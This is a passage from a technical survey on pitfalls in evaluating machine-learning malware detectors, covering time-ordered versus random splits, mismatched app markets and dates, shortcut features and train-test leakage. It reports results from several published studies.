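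MaMaDroid's published F1 score of 0.99 came from ten-fold cross-validation on a dataset that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues rounded the malware share to 90%, after checking that this made little difference, and then corrected the test conditions one at a time.

| Share of malware | Split | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 86%, original apps | Random | 0.99 |
| 90%, new apps | Random | 0.97 |
| 10%, new apps | Random | 0.83 |
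| 10%, new apps | Time-ordered | 0.32 |

How much of the inflation we attribute to the share of malware and how much to the random split depends on which we correct first. In the table, where we correct the share of malware first, it accounts for 0.14 and the random split for 0.51. If we instead put the apps in time order first and keep 90% malware in both training and testing, the score only drops from 0.97 to 0.96. Changing the share of malware to 10% then accounts for the remaining 0.64.

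When MaMaDroid is trained on 90% malware, it flags so much malware and goodware that it also catches most new malware, and a test set with little goodware gives it few chances to raise false alarms. Drebin follows the same pattern. It scores 0.98 with both faults, 0.94 after correcting only the time order, 0.91 after correcting only the share of malware, and 0.58 after correcting both.

A researcher who fixes only one of the two faults can therefore still get an excellent score and conclude that the other is harmless. Pendlebury and colleagues make this point about MaMaDroid. Its developers had followed earlier advice on time order in some of their experiments, but their goodware and malware came from different periods, which is a separate fault.

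### What a random split measures

Pendlebury and colleagues accept a random split as an estimate of how well a detector would do if software did not change, provided the share of malware is realistic and both classes come from the same period. Chow and colleagues likewise describe cross-validation as an upper bound on performance without drift.

Splitting files randomly into training and test sets is appropriate for some tasks. Suppose a company has an archive of a million old files, pays analysts to label a random tenth of them, and wants a detector to sort the rest. The unlabelled files come from the same years and malware families as the labelled ones, so a random split reproduces the real conditions. It doesn't do so for a scanner that checks new apps, because the scanner will have to catch malware written after it was trained.

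A random split can also help diagnose why a detector fails. If the detector scores badly even on a random split, its features probably cannot separate malware from benign software. If it scores well on a random split but badly on a time-ordered one, its features are adequate for the software in the collection, and the poor score is due to change over time.

A random split doesn't show which detector will age better. On a random split of the 2014–2016 apps, Drebin and DeepDrebin performed about equally well. When the apps were split in time order, DeepDrebin performed better overall, although Drebin did better in the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the neural network's internal features might be more durable. Kan and colleagues later found that DeepDrebin's advantage disappeared over four years, so even a two-year test in time order was too short to show which detector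 would age better.

### Unfamiliar malware or harder malware

Random and time-ordered splits test a detector on different apps. Cross-validation on the 2014–2016 collection covers all three years, whereas the time-ordered test covers only the last two. The score may drop in the time-ordered test because the training set no longer contains related samples, which would mean that the random split had inflated the score. But the later malware may also be harder for any detector, even one trained on similar samples, and the comparison would then exaggerate the inflation.

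A third experiment helps to separate them. Both TESSERACT studies retrained the detectors every month on all the apps seen so far and tested them on the next month's apps. This procedure obeys C1, and it tests the retrained detectors on the same apps as the detectors that were trained once. If the detectors trained once did badly only because those apps were harder, the retrained detectors should have done badly too.

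| Detector | Test years | F1 with monthly retraining | Loss compared with a random split | Further loss without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–2016 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Drebin | 2015–2018 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The scores with and without retraining are monthly averages. In each row, the larger loss occurs on identical test apps, so it comes from training data that was older and lacked the newer families, not from harder malware. Harder malware could explain at most the smaller loss, which also includes the effect of training without related apps from the same month or later.

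In the four-year test, the retrained Drebin averaged 0.81 in 2015 and 2016 and, by subtraction, about 0.78 in 2017 and 2018. The retrained DeepDrebin rose slightly, from 0.81 to about 0.83. Without retraining, Drebin's average fell from 0.61 in the first two years to 0.39 in the last two. So malware from 2017 and 2018 was about as easy to detect as malware from 2015 and 2016 for a detector with recent training data, but much harder for one whose training data ended in 2014.

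The test without retraining also used a smaller training set. It had 57,740 apps from 2014 (calculated by subtraction), while each round of cross-validation on the larger collection trained on about 233,000. This may account for some of the loss. But the training set stayed the same size throughout the test, so its size can't explain why Drebin's score kept falling, from 0.72 in 2015 to 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in 2017.

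Pendlebury and colleagues also reversed the order, training on newer apps and testing on older ones. Drebin then scored 0.76 and MaMaDroid 0.49, both higher than in the correct order. Higher scores would be expected if old malware families stay in circulation, because a recent collection then includes members of older families, while an old collection cannot include families that appeared later. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore consider such tests misleading. A high score on past malware is little evidence of how a detector will handle new threats.

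### A longer test with a million apps

Haque and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, using Drebin's features, and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The best was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Goodware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
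| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of missed malware is the safest column to compare across years because it does not depend on the mix of malicious and harmless apps. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of each, but they could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025, so part of the change in F1 between years reflects the changing mix. The share of missed malware rose from about one app in 58 to almost two in three. False alarms became slightly rarer, which fits the earlier finding that these detectors fail mainly by missing new malware.

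For the first row, Haque and colleagues held back the last month of each training year and trained on all the other months, rather than splitting the apps at random. The test on December 2013 still breaks C1 because the training set includes apps from January to November 2014. A strictly ordered baseline might be a little lower, but hardly low enough to explain a rise of this size in missed malware.

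The decline was also uneven. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The F1 scores behind the two later averages have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a researcher who tested on a single year could have reported either a mild loss or a near-total failure.

Haque and colleagues saw a different pattern when they trained the same kind of detector on 2012 apps from APIGraph, the collection with no clear trend in its families. Its F1 score fell from 0.86 on apps from 2013 to 0.67 on apps from 2014, but fell no further and was 0.68 on apps from 2015 to 2018. The rate of decay therefore depends on the collection as well as the detector, so a figure from one collection can't serve as a general rate for Android.

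### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues expected slower drift outside Android. They reasoned that Windows changes less often and that the PDF format is stable.

The Windows experiment used EMBER, a public collection with 255,499 harmless and 148,231 malicious programs from 2017 and 2018. A set of decision trees trained on the first three months and tested on the remaining 21 had an average F1 score of 0.80. The score fell after January 2018, mainly because recall dropped, and then levelled off.

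This looks like a milder version of the Android result, but it doesn't clearly show slow drift. EMBER's creators deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 part of the collection, so the later malware really was harder to detect, and some of the drop reflects that choice. The F1 score is also higher because 37% of the collection is malware, compared with 10% in the Android tests. Kan and colleagues give no random-split score for the same files, so we can't calculate how much such a split would have inflated the result.

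The PDF collection comes from Hidost, a tool that describes a document by its structure. It holds 1,465,737 harmless and 102,234 malicious files from 14 weeks in 2012. Kan and colleagues trained a random forest on the first four weeks and tested it on the other ten. The average F1 score (AUT, explained in a later section) was 0.97, with small dips in the third and fifth weeks.

They offer two explanations for this stability. Many malicious PDF files carry out their attack through embedded JavaScript, which may leave durable traces in the document's structure. Alternatively, ten weeks may have been too short for drift to show. The Android results support the second explanation. In the larger collection, Drebin's average F1 was 0.75 in the first three months after training and 0.74 in each of the next two quarters, before it fell to 0.62. Drebin would also have looked stable in a ten-week test.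 The PDF detector remained accurate for ten weeks, but this is weak evidence that PDF malware changes slowly.

More recent work on Windows shows that a test can obey C1 and still contain little that is new to the detector. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to compare the functions in a suspicious program with those in known malware and harmless programs. The reference programs first appeared before June 2022 and the test programs from June 2023 onwards, so the split is time-ordered. The detector had an F1 score of about 0.96.

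All the malware in this test, however, belongs to 17 families. The detector also identified the correct family with an F1 score of 0.95. It can only identify families in its reference collection, so most of the test malware must have come from those families. The result suggests that the method works well on later members of known families, but it is weak evidence about new ones. Reporting the family overlap next to the score would show readers this distinction.

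### Which date makes a file old

C1 requires a date for every sample, but an Android app has several. The build date, which AndroZoo lists as dex_date, records the last change to the file that contains the app's code. Google Play records when a developer uploaded the app. AndroZoo records when its crawler downloaded it, and VirusTotal when someone first submitted it for scanning.

These dates can put the same app on different sides of a split. Suppose a developer builds an app in November 2014 and uploads it to Google Play in March 2015, but nobody submits it to VirusTotal until August 2016. If a researcher trains on apps from 2014 and tests on apps from 2015 and 2016, the build date puts this app in the training set, although no defender could have downloaded it from the market in 2014. The upload date puts it in the third month of the test, and the VirusTotal date puts it in the twentieth.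 Using the build date lets future knowledge into the training set, even though the experiment formally obeys C1. Using the VirusTotal date makes an old app look new, which may make the later test months too easy.

Pendlebury and colleagues used build dates, as AndroZoo's maintainers recommended. They checked about 25,000 apps against VirusTotal and reported that the date of first submission always matched the build date within the period they studied. They also advise researchers to discard files with impossible dates and to look for apps that use features newer than their supposed date.

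Chow and colleagues consider build dates unreliable because attackers can easily change them and Android development tools released after 2016 remove them by default. The earlier check covered apps from 2014 to 2016, so it gives little reassurance about the build dates of newer apps.

Even a correct build date can mislead. Industrial partners told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware in circulation years after it first appeared. A build date places such an app in the year it was made, but users may encounter it much later.

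#### Sampling the same years twice

To see whether this affects a dataset, Chow and colleagues imitated the sampling of Transcendent, which matches Kan and colleagues' collection in size and period. They drew three samples from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025. Then they used the crawler's download dates to reconstruct AndroZoo as it was in early 2019, when the original researchers finished sampling, and drew three more. Both sets covered the same build years and used the same number of malicious apps per month and the same labeling rule.

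Samples drawn from AndroZoo in 2025 had a higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018 than samples drawn in 2019, and they varied less from one draw to the next. Between 2019 and 2025, AndroZoo had added apps with old build dates, which changed the population and mix of families for a given build year. A researcher who sampled apps from 2017 and 2018 in 2019 would therefore have found faster turnover than one who sampled those years in 2025.

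This experiment measured the families in the samples, not the scores of detectors trained on them. Higher overlap should make a test easier, but the size of the effect on F1 is still unknown. However, the result means that two research groups can use the same source, years and rules and still get different amounts of drift.

#### The case for upload dates

Chow and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to model an app market must use the dates on which apps entered it. They also used 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2023 to check whether the more widely available dates from AndroZoo and VirusTotal could replace upload dates. For each month, they compared the lists of apps that each source assigned to that month and scored their similarity from 0 (no apps in common) to 1 (identical lists).

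For malware, the average similarity to the upload dates was between 0.58 and 0.71 for AndroZoo's download dates, depending on the year, but only 0.14 to 0.23 for VirusTotal's submission dates. A constant delay could have produced such low figures, so Chow and colleagues also used a method that shifts and stretches one series of dates to fit the other. VirusTotal's dates still fitted badly, and for malware from 2023 they were no closer to the upload dates than random later dates.

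Upload dates suit a scanner that checks apps on Google Play, since they show when each app would have reached it. They are less useful elsewhere, because an app in several markets has several upload dates and Windows has no central market to supply them. Chow and colleagues cite a study that recommends VirusTotal's first submission date as the best estimate for Windows programs, and Karbab used such dates.

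VirusTotal's date may also be worth keeping for training samples, because C1 is meant to exclude samples that a developer could not have had at the time. An upload date shows only that an app was public, and antivirus companies may not have seen it or labelled it as malware until someone submitted it. The strictest test would therefore date each training sample by when defenders could have obtained it with a label, and each test sample by when users could have encountered it. With one date per app, researchers can approximate only one of these.

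Chow and colleagues followed their own advice when they compiled a new collection of 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, with 10% malware and upload dates throughout. In time-ordered tests, the average F1 scores of five detectors ranged from 0.27 to 0.46, with Drebin at 0.43. Upload dates alone can't explain these scores, because the collection also includes malware that fewer antivirus engines had flagged.

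## Malware and harmless software drawn from different sources

Researchers often collect harmless apps and malware separately. They can download recent harmless apps from Google Play, while their malware tends to come from a repository such as VirusShare or an older research collection. The two classes then differ in origin or date as well as behaviour, so a detector can score well by learning to recognise the origin or date. Those cues don't help when harmless and malicious apps come from the same market in the same month.

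### Biased samples and the shortcuts they create

Arp, Quiring and colleagues attribute this problem to sampling bias, which means that the collected data do not represent the files the detector will have to classify. The bias creates a spurious correlation, a pattern that separates the classes in the dataset but has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. In their example from network security, many of the attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, so a detector may learn that region's addresses instead of what an attack looks like.

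Sampling bias doesn't always create such a shortcut. If a researcher takes both malware and harmless apps from Google Play but intends the detector for Chinese markets, the sample is biased, but the detector can't use the source market to tell the two apart.

A shortcut can also arise without sampling bias. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) describes how malware authors often pack Windows programs. Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code, which hides it from static analysis. If packing really is more common in malware than in harmless software, even a representative sample will contain this pattern, and a detector may learn to recognise packing instead of harmful code.

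### Google Play goodware and Chinese malware

Arp, Quiring and colleagues measured the effect of an app's origin with two Android datasets. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One also had 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina, while the other had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. At least ten antivirus engines had flagged each malicious app. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with Opseqs' features, which are short sequences of instructions in an app's code.

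| Features | Source of malware | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese markets | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| Opseqs | Chinese markets | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 0.713 | 0.734 |

Drebin missed 3.6% of the Chinese malware but 15.4% of the Google Play malware. Its false-positive rate, calculated from precision and recall, also rose from about 0.3% to 0.6%, although the harmless apps were the same. Its accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980.

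The web address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to goodware. Harmful and harmless apps can both contain this address, but apps on Google Play have more reason to include it, for example to link to their own store page. The address helps to separate malware from goodware when all the malware comes from Chinese markets, but it should help much less when the malware also comes from Google Play.

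A second experiment by Arp, Quiring and colleagues makes it unlikely that recall dropped simply because malware that got past Google's checks is harder to recognise than the malware in the other dataset. They trained and tested Drebin within one market at a time, again with 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps. Recall was 0.846 for Google Play and lower for the Chinese markets, at 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina. Yet Drebin caught 96% of Chinese malware when the goodware came from Google Play. Chinese malware is therefore easy to tell apart from Google Play goodware without being easy to detect in general.

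Neither experiment controlled for the age of the apps, so part of the difference between the Chinese malware and the Google Play goodware may be due to age.

### How a detection threshold changes the market

Researchers can end up with malware and harmless apps from different markets without choosing a market, simply by sampling from AndroZoo and selecting malware by the number of antivirus engines that flag it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that about 80% of apps drawn from AndroZoo without any condition came from Google Play. With a threshold of ten detections, about 70% came from Chinese markets.

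In an invented example, a collection holds 80,000 apps from Google Play and 20,000 from Chinese markets. At least ten antivirus engines flag 1% of the Google Play apps and 10% of the Chinese ones, which gives 800 and 2,000 malicious apps. Chinese markets supply a fifth of the collection but 71% of the malware. If the researcher counts all the other apps as goodware, 81% of the goodware comes from Google Play.

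Chow and colleagues traced the markets of the apps in AndroZoo and in the Transcendent and APIGraph collections. Some apps appear in several sources.

| Collection | Goodware found in Google Play | Malware found in Google Play | Largest other source of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 94.9% | 29.5% | Anzhi, 29.3% |
| Transcendent | 95.3% | 49.3% | Anzhi, 37.6% |
| APIGraph | 99.99% | 10.1% | VirusShare, 81.9% |

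APIGraph took most of its goodware and malware from different sources. Transcendent sampled both classes from AndroZoo and still had a large mismatch. Along with family overlap, the mismatch in APIGraph may help explain why detectors scored higher on it than on Transcendent. The detectors' false-positive rates were also steadier on APIGraph, as would be expected if nearly all its goodware has the same recognisable origin.

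### Exchanging the markets

Chow and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of the market. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all the other markets in AndroZoo combined. They then trained detectors on different combinations of these apps and tested them with the markets either the same as in training or swapped. The table gives F1 scores for Drebin and for MalScan, a detector that analyses which functions in an app call one another.

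| Training goodware / malware | Test goodware / malware | Drebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play / other markets | Google Play / other markets | 0.899 | 0.814 |
| Google Play / other markets | Other markets / Google Play | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Other markets / Google Play | Other markets / Google Play | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| Other markets / Google Play | Google Play / other markets | 0.142 | 0.140 |
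| Google Play / Google Play | Google Play / Google Play | 0.776 | 0.841 |
| Other markets / other markets | Other markets / other markets | 0.658 | 0.614 |

The share of malware does not explain these differences, because it was the same in every row. According to the paper's appendix, each training set in these rows had 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious apps, and each test set had 4,500 harmless and 500 malicious apps. The tests therefore contained 10% malware, as C3 requires for Android.

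#### Why a score near zero is informative

Imagine a detector that uses only one string. It labels an app as harmless if the app contains play.google.com and as malware if it doesn't. Suppose that 98% of apps from Google Play contain the address, but only 2% of apps from other markets. On test sets of the same size as those above, the detector would give these results:

| Test goodware / malware | Malware caught | False alarms | F1 |
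|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play / other markets | 490 of 500 | 90 of 4,500 | 0.91 |
| Google Play / Google Play | 10 of 500 | 90 of 4,500 | 0.03 |
| Other markets / Google Play | 10 of 500 | 4,410 of 4,500 | 0.004 |

This detector uses no information about malware, yet it scores 0.91 when each class comes from its own market. After the exchange, it labels almost every app wrongly. Drebin's score falls similarly, from 0.899 to 0.082. Unlike the imaginary detector, Drebin can also find malware within Google Play when it is trained there, so its features contain useful information. But when each class came from its own market, Drebin seems to have classified apps mainly by market.

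Drebin's score of 0.082 on these test sets is lower than a detector would get by flagging half of the apps at random (about 0.17) or by flagging all of them (0.18). Unfamiliar apps alone don't explain this, because Drebin still scored 0.265 when Chow and colleagues trained it only on Google Play and tested it only on other markets. Doing worse than random guessing suggests that the detector was applying a rule that had become wrong.

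The F1 score doesn't quite prove this. A detector that flagged only 7% of apps at random would also score about 0.08, because it would miss nearly all the malware. A detector trained on equal numbers of both classes is unlikely to flag so few apps, but a published recall or false-positive rate would have shown whether this one did.

A detector can depend on the market even if its score isn't inflated. MalScan scored 0.814 when each class came from its own market, slightly less than its 0.841 within Google Play, yet the exchange reduced its score to 0.080. Researchers who looked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed the problem. The mismatch greatly inflated the score of another detector, Ramda, which scored 0.844 with separate markets but only 0.524 within Google Play.

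The score of 0.776 is a better estimate of how Drebin would perform on Google Play than 0.899 or 0.082, although it is probably still too high because Chow and colleagues did not put the apps in time order. The other two scores do not predict performance in use because real markets contain both kinds of app.

### Goodware and malware from different years

A difference in date can give away the class of an app just as a difference in market can. Pendlebury and colleagues rule this out with constraint C2. They divide the test period into slots, such as months, and require all the apps in a slot to come from the same time window:

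t_min ≤ time(s) ≤ t_max for every sample s in the slot, whether goodware or malware

C1 does not guarantee that malware and goodware come from the same period. A researcher could train on malware from 2014 and goodware from 2015, then test on malware from 2016 and goodware from 2017. Every training app is older than every test app, as C1 requires, but in both sets the goodware is newer than the malware.

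Pendlebury and colleagues recommend the same rule for training data. A mismatch only in the training data doesn't bias the evaluation, but it may make the detector sensitive to irrelevant differences.

Google adds new functions to Android's API and retires old ones, so an app's date is easy to guess from the functions it calls. If all the malware in a dataset is older than a certain function, any app in the dataset that calls the function must be harmless. The detector then learns to treat the call as a sign that an app is harmless, even if the function has nothing to do with safety.

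Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, found features in Drebin that reflected when an app was made rather than whether it was malicious. One was a Google advertising component released in 2013. When the malware was from 2010 to 2012 and the goodware from 2018 to 2020, this component was one of the strongest signs of goodware. When they reversed the periods, it became a sign of malware.

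They also measured how much the mismatch raised Drebin's score. Each dataset had 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless apps per year, and they used ten-fold cross-validation throughout.

| Malware from | Goodware from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 0.924 |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 0.954 |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 0.926 |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 0.993 |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 0.991 |

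The second and third rows show that a shorter period isn't enough to produce a score of 0.99. Old malware with new goodware is also the more common mismatch in practice, because researchers rarely update malware collections after release, while recent goodware is always available. DroidDeep, a published detector listed by Liu and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 0.995 with malware from 2011 to 2017 and goodware from 2020.

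Liu and colleagues then swapped the periods, much as Chow and colleagues later swapped the markets. A Drebin model trained on old malware and new goodware had an accuracy of 14% on new malware and old goodware. When the training and test sets were swapped, accuracy was 9%. Both results are much worse than random guessing, which would give 50% on these balanced data. This is stronger evidence of a learned shortcut than a low F1 score, because a detector that flagged very few apps would also have a low F1 score, but its accuracy would still be about 50%.

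#### When a mismatch lowers the score

Both TESSERACT studies tested how different periods affected detectors trained and tested with 10% malware. In each case, the test malware was newer than the training malware.

| Detector | Collection | F1, same periods | F1, different periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
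| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

In the first study, the mismatch raised both scores considerably, and Pendlebury and colleagues called the effect artificially high performance. In the larger collection, the mismatch lowered Drebin's score and hardly affected DeepDrebin's, and Kan and colleagues changed the description to "artificially inaccurate performance". The direction of the effect also depended on the share of malware in the training data. With 90% malware in training and 10% in the test, the mismatch raised Drebin's score slightly, from 0.39 to 0.42.

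One possible reason, suggested by the exchange experiments, is that a shortcut helps only while the test data have the same relation between class and date as the training data. For example, a detector trained on malware from 2014 and goodware from 2016 might learn that apps with functions introduced in 2015 are harmless. It would still detect malware from early 2015 that lacks these functions. By 2018 most malware may use them, and the detector would then miss it. The longer test period in the extended study would have given malware developers more time to adopt such functions. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also differed in their apps and number of features.

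A mismatch in dates can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is, so a low score is no evidence that the researchers matched the dates correctly.

### Matching the sources

C2 covers dates but not markets. The Transcendent collection satisfies all three TESSERACT constraints, yet 95% of its goodware and only 49% of its malware come from Google Play. Chow and colleagues therefore add a similar rule that requires the mix of markets to be the same for goodware and malware.

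The simplest way to follow this rule is to take both classes from a single market. This removes the market as a clue, but the result then applies only to that market. In the cross-market test, a detector trained on Google Play had an F1 score of 0.776 there and 0.265 elsewhere. A test limited to Google Play is suitable for a detector that reviews submissions to that store, but less suitable for one with a wider task. According to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), Google Play's machine-learning systems also analyse apps from alternative stores and web links, as well as sideloaded apps, which users install without going through the store.

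For such a detector, researchers can sample several markets, keep the same mix of markets in both classes, and report the result for each market. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin with 80% of each class from Google Play and 20% from other markets. It scored 0.774 on Google Play, 0.573 on the other markets, and 0.712 on a test set with the same mix as in training. The last figure alone does not show how much worse the detector did outside Google Play.

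Reporting results separately for each market requires enough malware and goodware from every market. Chow and colleagues had to combine all the markets except Google Play because most were too small on their own. The goodware and malware in this combined group may still come from different markets, so the score of 0.658 for "other markets" may also be somewhat inflated.

A matched mix can show whether a detector recognises malware without using the market as a clue, but it is unrealistic if malware is more common in some markets. To forecast overall performance, researchers have to weight each market's recall by the number of malicious apps the detector will receive from it, and each market's false-positive rate by the number of harmless apps.

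Another remedy, from statistics, is to give more weight to the kinds of app that are underrepresented in the sample. This requires an estimate of how likely each app was to enter the dataset. Arp, Quiring and colleagues point out that security researchers rarely have such an estimate.

Matching malware and harmless software on one property can leave other shortcuts in place. Mohammed and Zhang trained Windows detectors on 4,396 packed malicious programs and an equal number of harmless ones. Over six experiments, they raised the share of harmless programs that were packed from 0% to 100%, so in the last one, whether a file was packed could no longer separate the classes. Even so, the most important features in all six were mainly traces of packing, file metadata and fragments of text. Over 85% of the top features were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

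### Inspecting what a detector relies on

Researchers can look for shortcuts by finding out which features influence a detector's verdicts, which is how they found the play.google.com shortcut. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) also found this way that detectors that read a program's raw bytes relied heavily on empty space left by the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program.

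Some shortcuts, though, look like good evidence. In the dataset with old malware and new goodware, one of Drebin's main signs of malware was the function getDeviceId. Google had discouraged developers from using this function since 2017, so it was also a sign of an app's age. An analyst could easily have missed this, because the function reads a phone's unique identifier, which is useful for spying on the owner. When Liu and colleagues reversed the periods, the function became a sign of goodware.

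The tools for inspection have their own errors. A widely used one, SHAP, divides the credit for a verdict among the features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that one version of it can give credit to a feature the detector never uses. Suppose a detector's score depends only on feature B, while feature R tends to occur in the same files. For a file with R, the credit that SHAP gives to R is

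½ × (average score of files with R − average score of all files)

If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.5, R gets a credit of 0.2 as evidence of malware. In another dataset, where files with R have an average score of 0.3, the credit becomes −0.1. R then seems to be evidence of harmless software, even though the detector is the same in both cases and ignores R.

SHAP can also make an important clue look weak by dividing its credit among similar features. When Mohseni and colleagues added copies of 20 features to a Windows dataset, the original features lost about half their credit to the copies, while detection was as good as before. Researchers using SHAP could therefore miss a clue to an app's market that is spread over dozens of strings, because each string would get only a little credit.

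Deleting one such string may not be enough either. Opseqs uses only instruction sequences, so web addresses can't affect it, but its recall fell even more than Drebin's when the malware came from Google Play. The code itself probably contains traces of the market it came from.

A better check is to remove the suspected clue and measure the score again. Arp, Quiring and colleagues did this with programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code. Many programmers in the dataset had copied their own unused template code into every file. Accuracy fell by 48% when the researchers deleted this code from the test files, which shows that the programs had relied on it. Accuracy fell by only 6% to 7% when they also deleted the code from the training files and retrained, so most of the accuracy did not depend on having the templates.

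Swapping markets or dates serves a similar purpose without requiring researchers to identify individual features. However, it can reveal only the kinds of difference they thought to swap, and it requires enough apps of both classes from each source.

### When origin is a legitimate warning sign

*The Company You Keep* notes that some app stores contain much more malware than others. An app's origin is therefore useful to a scanner on a phone that installs apps from several stores, but useless to a store checking its own submissions, which all have the same origin. Arp, Quiring and colleagues accept that a correlation can be spurious in one setting and valid in another, and they advise researchers to define the detector's purpose before judging what it has learned.

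Even when an app's origin helps predict whether it is malicious, a dataset that draws malware and harmless apps from separate markets greatly exaggerates the origin's importance. A detector trained on it learns that every app from Google Play is harmless and every app from elsewhere is malicious. The detector may also identify the origin from strings that an attacker can change. A malware author could add the string play.google.com to an app without affecting what the app does.

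A developer can avoid both problems by training the detector on matched sources and taking the store into account afterwards. An alarm is more likely to be correct in a store with more malware, so the scanner could block flagged apps from such a store and send those from cleaner stores for a second check. This requires a reliable record of where each app came from and a current estimate of how much malware each store contains.

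## Test samples that leak into training

Researchers can match the dates, markets and share of malware correctly and still let information about the test samples into training. Arp, Quiring and colleagues call training with data that would not be available in practice "data snooping", and they distinguish three kinds. Temporal snooping means ignoring the order of samples in time, as a random split does. Selective snooping, covered in a later section, means cleaning the dataset with information a developer would not have. Test snooping, the subject of this section, means using the test set before the final evaluation, for example to choose features or settings.

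Copies of test files in the training set have much the same effect, even if the researcher never looks at the test set. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) point out that Arp, Quiring and colleagues don't include duplicates among the pitfalls they describe. Liu's team also found many duplicates in time-ordered splits, so obeying C1 doesn't remove them.

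### Near-duplicates in malware images

Some classifiers treat a program as a picture, with each byte as a shade of grey from 0 to 255 and the bytes wrapped into rows of a fixed width. Papers that use the standard collections of these images usually report accuracies of 97% to 99%. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked ten of these collections for duplicates.

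The usual way to find duplicates is to compare file hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents. But two Android apps that differ only in their version number and signing certificate have different file hashes, even though they have the same code and therefore the same image. Larson and Leach hashed the pixels instead. They also computed a 64-bit perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the image does, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their perceptual hashes differed in at most four bits.

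No two files in MalNet-Tiny, a collection of Android malware, had the same hash, yet 14.9% of its test images were identical to a training image. Including near-duplicates raised the share to 36.2%. In the published split of MaleVis, a Windows collection, the share was 50.6%.

Larson and Leach measured the effect on accuracy using the seven collections small enough to train on repeatedly. They trained a neural network, ResNet-50, on a random split of each collection. They then removed all but one image from each group of near-duplicates, split the remaining images at random and trained again.

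| Collection | Task | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, duplicates removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 25 families | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 |
| Dumpware10 | 11 classes | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 |
| AndroDex | Malware or goodware | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 |
| Virus-MNIST | 10 clusters | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| MaleVis | 26 classes | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 43 types | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 |
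| MOTIF | 323 families | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 |

The losses on Malimg and Dumpware10 are within the margin of error. About a third of Malimg's test images have a near-duplicate in training under a random split, but its families are so easy to tell apart that these copies barely improve the network's accuracy. The share of leaked images therefore doesn't reliably predict how much leakage inflates accuracy, so researchers have to measure the inflation for each collection.

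Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. Larson and Leach checked this on the five collections with clear losses. They put the copies of training images back but kept out all copies of test images. The training sets became 1.2 to 2.3 times as large, but accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points. The losses therefore came from test images with a copy in training.

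Larson and Leach used the dates in MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware, to train on samples that appeared up to January 2020 and test on 299 later ones. For comparison, they made random splits with the same number of samples per family. Under the random splits, 17% to 18% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, and accuracy was 45%. Under the time-ordered split, 2.3% had one, and accuracy was 21%.

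Accuracy dropped by 25 points partly because the test had fewer near-duplicates and partly because later malware is harder to classify. If the network classified every leaked image in the random splits correctly, it classified roughly 34% of the others correctly. At that rate, its accuracy on a test with 2.3% leakage would be about 35%. The loss of near-duplicates would then explain about 10 of the 25 points, or fewer if the network could have classified some leaked images correctly without the leak, and later malware would explain the rest.

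Most of these tests sort malware into families, types or clusters. In the table, only AndroDex tests how well a detector separates malware from goodware, which is often easier because the detector need not tell related families apart. ResNet-50 showed a clear loss of 3.7 points on AndroDex, but for two other networks the margin of error for the loss included zero.

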